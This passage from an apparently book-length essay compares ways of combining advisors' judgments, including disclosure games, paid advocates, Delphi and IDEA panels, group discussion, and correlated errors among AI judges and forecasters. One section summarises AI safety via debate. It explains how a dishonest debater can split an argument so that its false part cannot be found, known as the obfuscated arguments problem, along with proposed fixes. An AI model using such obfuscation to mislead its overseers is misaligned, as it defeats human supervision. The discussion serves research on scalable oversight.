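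If both companies keep quiet, each sells to 25 percent of the patients. If only one discloses, its share falls to 20 percent and its rival's rises to 40. If both disclose, each gets 34 percent. Each company therefore does better by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does, and the patients learn nothing, even though both companies would sell more if they agreed to disclose. But if each company can also publish the facts about the other's drug, each gains by exposing its rival, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by changing what it does on its own.

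The director should therefore give both advocates access to all the records, so that the advocate for closing the bridge can see the city's repair files and the advocate for keeping it open can see the diver's report. If each can prove facts only about his own side's work, she may end up like the patients.

Other research confirms that competition alone may not protect a naive audience. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, studied sellers who compete with each other but all want to sell, and some of whose buyers don't draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence about quality. They found that neither competition nor the presence of shrewder customers necessarily protects these buyers.

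Even opposed advocates may hold back evidence if proving a fact is expensive. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that an extra advisor can then leave a decision-maker worse off. People with different beliefs each expect new evidence to move the others toward their own view. An advocate who is sure that a bridge is sound therefore expects his opponent's evidence to help him, so he may not pay to document his own. If hiding or falsifying facts is expensive instead, the effect can reverse, giving each advisor more reason to be open when the others are.

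### Paying people to look

Someone has to find information, such as a bridge's original drawings in an archive, before anyone can disclose it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how an employer should pay people to gather information when she can't see how hard they look and can base their pay only on what she decides. Dewatripont and Tirole concluded that two advocates with opposite causes serve her better than one unbiased investigator.

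An example with invented numbers illustrates the reason. The city archive may hold drawings that show shallow foundations, which would favour closing the bridge. A railway company's archive may hold old load tests that show spare strength, which would favour keeping it open. A trip to either archive costs the searcher £100 worth of his time and turns up a useful document half the time. The director will close the bridge if she sees only the drawings and keep it open if she sees only the load tests. If she sees both or neither, she will impose a weight limit.

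Suppose she hires one investigator and promises him a fee for each of the three decisions. The chances of each decision depend on where he goes.

| Where he searches | Close | Keep open | Weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City archive only | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Railway archive only | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both archives | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it. So whatever fees she sets, searching both archives earns him on average no more than the better of the two single trips, and it costs him another £100. He will therefore never make both trips. A second trip can hurt him because a second document can cancel the first, and the director then imposes the same weight limit as if he had stayed at home.

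Now suppose she hires two advocates, and promises £440 to one if she closes the bridge and £440 to the other if she keeps it open. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time and earns £110 on average, for a trip that costs him £100. An advocate who doesn't search can't win, because she never chooses his side without his document. So both search, and she pays £220 on average, only £20 more than the two trips cost.

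This advantage exists only if she can't pay for the documents themselves. If she could offer one investigator £220 for every useful document of either kind, he would make both trips and cost her the same. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that pay for the information provided. It still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when they act as advocates. One likely reason is that people who care about the outcome will work for less money.

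Some of the benefit in other models of advocacy comes from employing two people. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which two advocates each receive a separate piece of evidence, while an unbiased investigator receives only one piece. A fair test of opposition would compare two advocates with two neutral investigators.

Advisors who submit their advice independently have less reason to search for information than advisors who argue, because whoever searches does all the work and shares the benefit with everyone else. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this a classic public goods problem. Hanson's market reduces it by letting the advisor who searches profit from what he finds.

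The drawback of this arrangement is that the director has turned two advisors into persuaders. If the advocate for keeping the bridge open finds a report of cracks among the load tests, he won't mention it, and she has to hope that his opponent looks there too. It takes experiments to find out whether real advocates search as hard as the theory predicts.

### Settling a long argument with one check

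Sometimes the facts are available, but the argument built on them is too long for the judge to follow. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In this zero-sum game, two systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

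"AI Safety via Debate" introduces the method with an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate after the second statement would have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport. After the third, the judge would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debaters raise only the points that decide the choice and leave out the rest of what could be said about beaches and weather.

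Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to show how far this could go. They replaced the judge with a program H that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P.

With one very powerful advisor to give it arguments, H can handle the larger class NP. A question q belongs to this class if the answer is yes exactly when

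∃x H(q, x),

which means that there is some argument x that H will accept. Adding an opponent changes the condition to

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

so the argument x now has to survive every possible reply y. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since real debaters won't play perfectly and real judges aren't programs.

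A disputed sum shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take her far too long to work out. The city logged the weight in tonnes of each of the 1,024 lorries that crossed the bridge last month. The haulier's friend says the weights add up to 20,480. His opponent has added them up and gets 20,500. The director has time to look up only one entry.

She asks the haulier's friend for a separate total for each half of the log and checks that the two add up to 20,480. If his overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and his opponent says which. The haulier's friend then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process.

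| Halvings so far | Entries in dispute | Haulier's friend's total | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 20,500 |
| 1 | 512 | 10,230 | 10,250 |
| 2 | 256 | 5,110 | 5,130 |
| 9 | 2 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 | 1 | 24 | 44 |

After ten halvings they disagree about one lorry. The director looks it up, finds 44 tonnes, and rules against the haulier's friend. She has done ten additions and checked one number. A log of about a million lorries would need only twenty halvings. If the friend's original total had been right, he could have given a true figure at every step, and his opponent could not have won. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

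Without an opponent, she could only check entries at random. If one entry is false, a single check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, and a hundred checks would find it less than 10 percent of the time.

She could also pool independent totals. Suppose five clerks add up the log separately and report 20,480, 20,500, 20,500, 20,500 and 20,512. The median, 20,500, is correct, and if the clerks make their mistakes independently, she may need nothing more. But the five totals don't show where the error lies, so she has no specific entry to check. If most of the clerks had worked from a copy with the same typing mistake, the median would have been wrong. A debate would expose that mistake if one of the debaters had the original log.

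### What the opponent and the judge must be able to do

The halving method works because the opponent can do the roughly one thousand additions needed to know which half is false at every step. If he guessed instead, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the false entry, no better than the director's single random check.

Irving and colleagues accept that debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. With AI systems, they propose having a model debate a copy of itself, but a director can't copy her advisors. If one of them is a persuader who is only better at talking, his opponent can still use the log to refute him. A persuader who is also the better engineer can choose claims that his opponent can't assess.

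The judge must also be able to check the last step. In the dispute over the sum, she can read a number in a log. In the dispute over the bridge, the two engineers might narrow their disagreement to whether loose stone of a certain size would stay in place during a severe flood, which she can't look up. Irving and colleagues hope that a judge can often check the logic of a step without understanding all its terms, but they call this an empirical question. They also worry about *belief bias*, judging an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several judges, which would bring pooling back at the end of the debate.

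In many decisions, no single step settles the answer. One debater can then summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that they don't know whether it works in general. Chance makes debate harder because a debater describing how a random process might unfold can choose steps that are each plausible, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, and, as with paltering, checking any one step won't expose him.

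Above all, honesty has to be the winning strategy. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. Their debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the true one. But a director who assigns the sides may force one advisor to defend a falsehood, and must then rely on that advisor losing.

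The rules of the debate affect how easily a dishonest debater loses. Irving and colleagues would have the judge rule against a debater as soon as his opponent refutes one of his points, but they expect that judges may still be swayed by his other points. Preventing a dishonest debater from changing his answer also helps. In their only formal experiment, two debaters took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a computer program that acted as the judge. The program was right 88.9 percent of the time if the dishonest debater had to name his false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if he didn't. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, however, so the experiment assumed that the facts were provable.

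Later work found a more serious weakness. A dishonest debater can break his case into many parts, only one of them false, so that neither side can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives an example that it credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Two debaters disagree about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. A quick test can show that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which neither of them can do. Similarly, an engineer given a 300-page structural analysis with an impossible conclusion could know that it contains an error but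 be unable to find it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have tried to repair the theory in two papers. The 2018 result allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the three limited the debaters to polynomial time as well, and proved that, under certain assumptions, debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning so fully that a person with enough time could check it all, which would exclude an engineer's hunch about a pier. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addressed the hidden flaw by having the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than identify the false one. If neither side can tell the false part from the others,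 the dishonest debater can't easily exploit the opponent's uncertainty. *How to Avoid Debate* drops the opponent and develops similarly efficient methods in which the judge questions a single advisor.

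## The case for judging alone first, arguing second and pooling last

The director can use both methods by collecting sealed estimates from her five advisors, letting them question one another's reasons, then collecting a second set of sealed estimates and taking its median. Supporters of this sequence think that pooling and argument serve different purposes, and that the order matters. The first estimates record what each advisor thought before the others could influence him. During the discussion, advisors share facts that others don't know. Each advisor then decides in private how far to change his estimate, which makes it harder for the loudest member to settle the matter for everyone.

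Her advisors first wrote 1, 2, 2, 3 and 17 percent. Suppose the man who wrote 17 tells the others about the scoured riverbed, someone tells him about the loose stone, and they argue about whether the stone would stay in place during a flood. They then write 3, 5, 6, 6 and 9 percent. The median rises from 2 to 6, above her limit of 4, so she closes the bridge. The diver's report did not affect the first median because only one advisor knew about it, but all five knew about it by the second round.

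If the advisors had talked before writing anything, she would never have learned that four of them began by thinking the risk was small. Later speakers might also have repeated earlier ones, as people did in the urn experiment. If she had ended the meeting with a show of hands, anyone who still had doubts would have had to admit them in front of colleagues.

### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure of this kind is the *Delphi method*, whose panel members never need to meet. As Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) describe it in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, each member first forms a judgment independently. Members can't see each other's answers at this stage, so they can't copy them or defer to them.

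A moderator then gives the panel everyone's judgments and reasons, but withholds the names. The members can't tell whether an estimate of 17 percent came from the chief engineer or the newest recruit, so its author's rank can't sway them. They may then revise their answers without admitting to their colleagues that they were wrong, because their colleagues don't know what they wrote before. The panel repeats the cycle until it reaches a consensus.

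Anonymity removes the advantage of a senior post or a loud voice, but not the advantage of writing well. It may even help a persuader, because readers who don't know that an argument comes from the haulier's friend can't allow for his interest in the bridge. The moderator also has a good deal of power, since a slanted summary would reach everyone.

Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright that found Delphi panels more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and equally accurate in two. The review also favoured Delphi over groups whose members worked independently. A count of studies doesn't show how large the gains were. Repeating the process until everyone agrees may push members to give up sound objections just to finish.

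The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) avoids that pressure by stopping after two rounds and not asking for agreement. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) criticise the assumption that a panel of experts should aim for consensus. Their procedure combines the final estimates by a formula, even if the experts still disagree.

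| Step | What each advisor does | What he can't see | Reason for hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Studies the question, then gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound | The others' estimates | His answer should reflect what he knows himself |
| Discuss | Compares his estimate with the others' and questions their evidence | Who gave which estimate, if the organisers use code names | Rank should count for less |
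| Estimate | Gives a second estimate | The others' new estimates | He can hold out against the group without having to say so |
| Aggregate | Nothing, because the organisers do the calculation | | |

The bounds show the director how confident each advisor is in the estimate, which a single figure does not. An advisor who writes 2 percent with a range of 1 to 3 claims to know much more than one who writes 2 percent with a range of 0 to 20.

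Discussion also lets advisors find out whether they have answered the same question. Suppose two of the five took "serious failure" to mean a collapse, while the other three counted any damage that would stop the traffic. The median of their answers would not estimate either risk. No formula can detect this from the numbers, but the advisors may notice it within minutes of starting to explain their answers.

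Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded and how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They assigned 76 participants at random to eight groups, worked with them remotely, and later compared the estimates with what happened. A group's pooled estimate was almost always better than individual estimates. The discussion and second round cleared up ambiguous wording and improved individual and group judgments.

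The repliCATS project uses IDEA to predict whether published research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) note in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* that several large projects in the social sciences and other fields have found that many published claims do not replicate, so such predictions are needed. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* describes the steps. Experts read background information on a claim and anonymously give a probability that it will replicate, with their reasons. They then see how their estimates differ from others', discuss the differences, and give a second anonymous probability.

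Some of the protocol's developers report in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that it has helped experts make accurate predictions about replication, and they recommend a similar process for peer review of journal articles. But accurate final predictions don't show that the discussion made them accurate. The experts might have done as well with their first answers, or with more time to think. Testing this requires a comparison with people who answer twice without talking to each other.

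### Many small discussions

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) made that comparison with the audience of a public event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked 5,180 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each estimate. The audience then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private. The main analysis used the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete records.

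The average of four groups' answers had 49.2 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. The groups' answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates. Discussion had therefore corrected some of the shared error, which averaging more first estimates can't do.

On the four questions that nobody discussed, answering a second time reduced the error of the averaged estimates by less than 3 percent. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven formulas for combining members' estimates, including taking the median and following the most confident member. The groups' real answers were more accurate than all seven, so the groups had done more than find a good formula. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the main way they had reached agreement.

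The results also support a private final round. Averages of people's second private estimates were more accurate overall than averages of the answers their groups had agreed on, although this varied by question. Answering privately let people give their own view even after the group had compromised.

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. The identity for averages shows that averaging removes more error when the estimates in a pool differ more. Estimates from people in five different groups are therefore more useful than estimates from five people who have just agreed with each other. When the researchers drew each person from a different group, the error of the average was 26 percent lower than when they drew the same number of people from shared groups. The average of five estimates made after discussion, each from a different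 group, was more accurate than the average of every first estimate in the auditorium.

A director with twenty advisors would do well to hold four separate meetings of five, but the results are less encouraging for a director with only five advisors. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five independent first estimates, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because participants were answering general-knowledge questions and, as Navajas and colleagues acknowledge, had no strategic reason to push for a particular answer.

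A later study is more encouraging about single groups. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in online chatrooms with 125 groups of four. This time, the groups' agreed answers had 39 percent less error than the averages of their members' first estimates. The researchers also had a record of every conversation and could examine what the successful groups did.

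They give the example of four people who guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. The group could discard the extremes and average the other two, which gives 350 metres. Or it could reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. That also gives 350 metres, but the members can now question both the number of storeys and their height. Groups that broke the problem down in this way tended to be more accurate than those that combined their guesses, even though their members had started out equally accurate.

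To test whether the method caused the difference, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told half of another 60 groups to break the problem down and half to combine their guesses. The groups that broke it down had less error, but the difference was small (p = 0.039) and the 95 percent range for its size included zero. In a further experiment with 160 people, breaking the problem down also helped people working alone, but it reduced error more in groups. People in groups more often used phrases such as "too much" or "too little" to correct a figure.

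The director's advisors could do the same. They might put the chance of a severe flood this year at 20 percent, the chance that such a flood would wash away the loose stone at 50 percent, and the chance that the exposed pier would then fail at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives a risk of 6 percent. If one advisor puts the risk at 2 percent and another at 10, they may find that they agree about the flood and the pier and differ only about the stone, so they can investigate that.

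### Human forecasts

Most of these experiments asked about facts that somebody could have looked up. *Democratic forecast* (Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2022) tested small groups of ordinary citizens, without special training, on events that had not yet happened. Discussing a question and agreeing on an answer made individual predictions more accurate, and the average of as few as two groups' agreed predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual predictions.

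The Good Judgment Project provides evidence on a larger scale. From 2011 to 2015, its volunteers forecast world events in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community, and some worked in teams that used an online forum. In *Compromising improves forecasting*, Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023) analysed 3,067 forecasters in 88 of these teams and found that the average of a team's forecasts was consistently more accurate than its members' individual forecasts.

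That result is little evidence about the effect of discussion. The analysis used *Brier scores*, which are based on the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The identity for averages guarantees that the squared error of a team's average forecast is no larger than its members' average squared error, even if the members have never spoken.

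In a more relevant finding from the project, Ferreiro and colleagues report that people who held continuous discussions made more accurate predictions than both people who worked alone and people who could see information about others' views but couldn't discuss it. The benefit of discussion therefore didn't come only from seeing other people's numbers.

Ferreiro and colleagues also cite an estimate by Satopää and colleagues that about half of the gains from interaction come from less noise (random scatter in the judgments), a quarter from less bias, and a quarter from better information. On this estimate, passing on facts accounts for only a small part of the benefit.

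Discussion sometimes changes very little. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records and specialists in particular dangers to estimate the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. They forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. The specialists started out much more worried than the other forecasters, and a wide gap remained at the end.

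The gap might have persisted because people were stubborn, because both groups already knew the main arguments, or because they disagreed about something no available evidence could settle. Nobody can yet check which group was right about 2100. When opinion divides this way, a single median hides the division and depends on how many people from each group happened to take part. A decision-maker learns more from a separate figure for each group, along with each group's reasons for rejecting the other's figure.

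### Forecasts by AI models

Engineers can put AI models through the same sequence. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions with known answers from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, three models separately wrote a forecast and their reasons, then read what the other two had written and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three, and Schneider and Schramm compared this median before and after the exchange. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025. Others contained three copies of one of them.

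The study measured accuracy by *log loss*. If a forecaster gives probability r to the outcome that occurs, the log loss is −ln r, and lower is better. Hanson's market scoring rule uses the same logarithm with the opposite sign.

| Probability given to what happened | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

A forecaster who says 50 percent every time therefore scores 0.69, while one who is confidently wrong pays a heavy penalty.

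Schneider and Schramm also varied the information the models received. For each question, they used a model to turn human forecasters' comments into three summaries. In some groups each model received all three, and in others each received only one. For a question about whether weekly US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000, one summary reported that claims had recently reached 247,000, another described job cuts and weak hiring, and the third listed the states where claims had risen or fallen most.

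| Models in the group | Summaries each model received | Log loss before exchange | Log loss after exchange | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | All three | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | One each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | All three | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | One each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if exchange had no effect. Only the top row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement in that row, 0.020, is small, roughly what a forecaster would gain by consistently giving the outcome that occurred a probability of 61.8 percent instead of 60.6 percent.

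Running four tests also raises the chance that one of them will produce a low p-value by luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0125, and 0.017 is above that. Schneider and Schramm didn't apply this correction. The result is reasonable grounds for trying exchange between different models, but it needs repeating.

The scores of copies of one model fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies may share the same errors because they have the same training. If so, reading its copies' reasoning is unlikely to help a model correct its errors.

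The study was also meant to test whether exchange works by pooling facts. If it does, models that each hold a different summary should gain more from talking than models that all hold the same three. Different models gained about the same in both conditions, 0.022 and 0.020. But Schneider and Schramm found that, before any exchange, models with all three summaries were not reliably more accurate than models with none. Since the facts didn't reliably help the models that had them, passing them on was unlikely to help the others. We therefore can't tell from this study whether exchange brings out useful facts that only one advisor holds.

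The improvement among different models that all had the same information must have come from something other than exchanging information, such as noticing a weak step in another model's reasoning. Human experts may benefit in the same way. Schneider and Schramm report that Fraser and colleagues found experts were better calibrated after discussion, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, even though they all had the same background materials.

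### When the second estimates are no longer independent

One objection is that discussion can make advisors' errors much more alike. If the haulier's friend has won over his colleagues, all five may write 1 percent. A second private round can't undo that, because the advisors are still influenced by what they heard.

Defenders of the sequence reply that the first estimates are still on record. When the median rises from 2 to 6 percent, the director can ask each advisor what changed his mind. If they point to the diver's report, she can read it. If they can say only that a colleague sounded confident, she has good reason to go back to the first estimates. If she had only held a meeting, she would have nothing to compare its conclusion with.

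This reply is limited because the record shows that opinions moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth. A persuader who relies on selected facts can give the advisors accurate reasons for changing their minds, which they will repeat to the director in good faith.

The first estimates may not have been independent either. In the forecasting experiment in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, people made an initial forecast and then searched the web privately before discussing anything. The more alike two people were, the more closely their forecasts matched after the search.

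The Buenos Aires results suggest a way to preserve more independence without giving up discussion. If the director can find ten advisors, she can divide them into two groups of five that don't communicate, and have each group go through the whole sequence. The haulier's friend can then persuade the members of only one group. If its median falls to 1 percent while the other group's rises to 6, she knows to find out what one group heard that the other didn't.

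## Does discussion leave advisors' errors independent?

Dividing ten advisors into two groups that don't communicate is worthwhile only if people who talk tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion usually does make their errors less independent, but advisors' errors may be strongly correlated even if they have never spoken.

### What correlated advisors are worth

Suppose n advisors make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the advisors' average then has variance

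σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If m advisors were fully independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of advisors*, which is how many independent advisors the actual group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.7) = 9/6.6, or about 1.4.

| Correlation of errors | 5 advisors are worth | 9 advisors are worth | 100 advisors are worth |
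|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of advisors never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors, no matter how many the director adds. With a correlation of 0.7, a hundred advisors are hardly better than five.

The formula is exact for averages and approximate for votes. In the earlier example, where the inspection summaries mislead every advisor about one bridge in five, the correlation is only 0.11. Even this small correlation makes a huge group worth only about nine independent advisors. If nine independent advisors were each right 62 percent of the time, their majority would be right 77 percent of the time. The true limit in that example was 80 percent, so the approximation is fairly good.

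### Why sealed envelopes don't guarantee independence

Advisors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if something else influences them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, used this to object to Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem assumes that once we know the right answer, we can learn nothing more about one juror's vote from another's. That is true only if the right answer is the only thing that affects more than one juror.

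In their example, jurors see more good in a defendant on sunny days, and we already know that this defendant is innocent. If the first juror votes to acquit, the day is more likely to be sunny, so the second juror is more likely to acquit too. The two votes are correlated, although neither juror has influenced the other.

Shared evidence is a more serious common cause of error. Jurors don't see the crime, only traces of it such as fingerprints and witness reports. If all the witnesses lie, they mislead every juror.

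Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that opinions are independent once we hold *all* their common causes fixed, if no opinion affects another. Sealed envelopes meet that condition, but Condorcet's conclusion still doesn't follow. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches only the proportion of easy problems, meaning those where the evidence doesn't mislead. That proportion was 80 percent in the example of the inspection summaries.

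Larger groups still did better in that example, but only because the advisors were exactly as bad at the hard problems as they were good at the easy ones. Without that symmetry, a larger group can do worse even if most problems are easy. Suppose 60 percent of bridges are easy, and each advisor is right about 90 percent of the easy bridges and 45 percent of the hard ones. One advisor is then right 72 percent of the time, and a majority of five is right 76 percent of the time. But the majority of a very large group is right only 60 percent of the time, because it is almost certain to be wrong about every hard bridge. The director should therefore stop at a handful of advisors.

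Discussion lets advisors influence one another's opinions, which is the one thing the envelopes prevented. This influence adds to the sources of correlated error that the advisors already share.

### Juries of AI models

Engineers often have several AI models judge another model's work and then take a vote. The judges usually don't communicate, so these panels show how correlated their errors are before any discussion.

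Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to pick the better of two answers in a deliberately tricky test. Each jury was one model asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies. The correlations between jurors' errors were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax family. Five Qwen3 jurors were therefore worth little more than one independent juror, and five MiniMax jurors were worth about 1.3 to 1.4.

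The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time alone and 48.2 percent as a jury of five. If the jurors' errors had been independent, the jury would have been right only about 43 percent of the time, because each juror was right less than half the time. Correlation between jurors limits how much voting can lower accuracy as well as how much it can raise it. Across all the juries on this test, predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues accounted for the measured correlation, the predictions were typically off by 0.8 points.

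High correlations are unsurprising when one model answers repeatedly, but different models also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies as these models would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

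Agreement among the nine was also weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

Judges might fail together because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli checked this by grouping the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. The "right" answer was whatever most of those annotators had said, so nine models could still share a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence and be marked wrong. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.0 judges on a different task with fixed correct answers.

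Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. A director who replaces her weakest models with more accurate ones may therefore make the panel's errors less independent.

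On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but others probably came from a model that had the law right and was outvoted. Discussion could help if such a model could persuade the rest.

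### Voting compared with mutual revision

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model debate by reading one another's answers and revising their own. They then compared a vote on the first answers with a vote on the revised ones. The table gives the percentage of group answers that were correct. The debate figures are from after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers.

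| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama3.1-8B, vote | Llama3.1-8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Grade-school maths problems | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Common-sense questions | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
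| Labelling chatbot replies | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Voting scored about three points higher than debate on average for both models. For Qwen, the whole difference came from the arithmetic test. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.2 percent with voting and 73.4 with debate, while Llama averaged 69.7 with voting and 67.2 with debate. Extending the debate to five rounds lowered both models' averages further. Single copies averaged 72.1 percent for Qwen and 62.0 for Llama, so most of the benefit of using five copies came from counting their first answers.

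Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how advisors change their minds. Picture each advisor's belief as a bag of counters, some marked "right" and some "wrong" (he can't see which is which). If a of his S counters are marked "right", he gives the right answer with probability p = a/S. He then reads m answers, including his own, and adds a matching counter for each. If c of those answers are right, his new probability is

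(a + c) / (S + m).

When the advisors are equally good, each answer he reads is right with probability p. On average, then, c equals mp. Since a equals Sp, his expected new probability is

(Sp + mp) / (S + m) = p.

Any one round may raise or lower his chance of being right, but on average that chance stays the same. This is also true of every later round, so mathematicians would call his chance of being right a *martingale*.

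Take five advisors who each start with six right counters out of ten, and so are right 60 percent of the time.

| Right answers among the five | How often this happens | Each advisor's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 46.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.0% |

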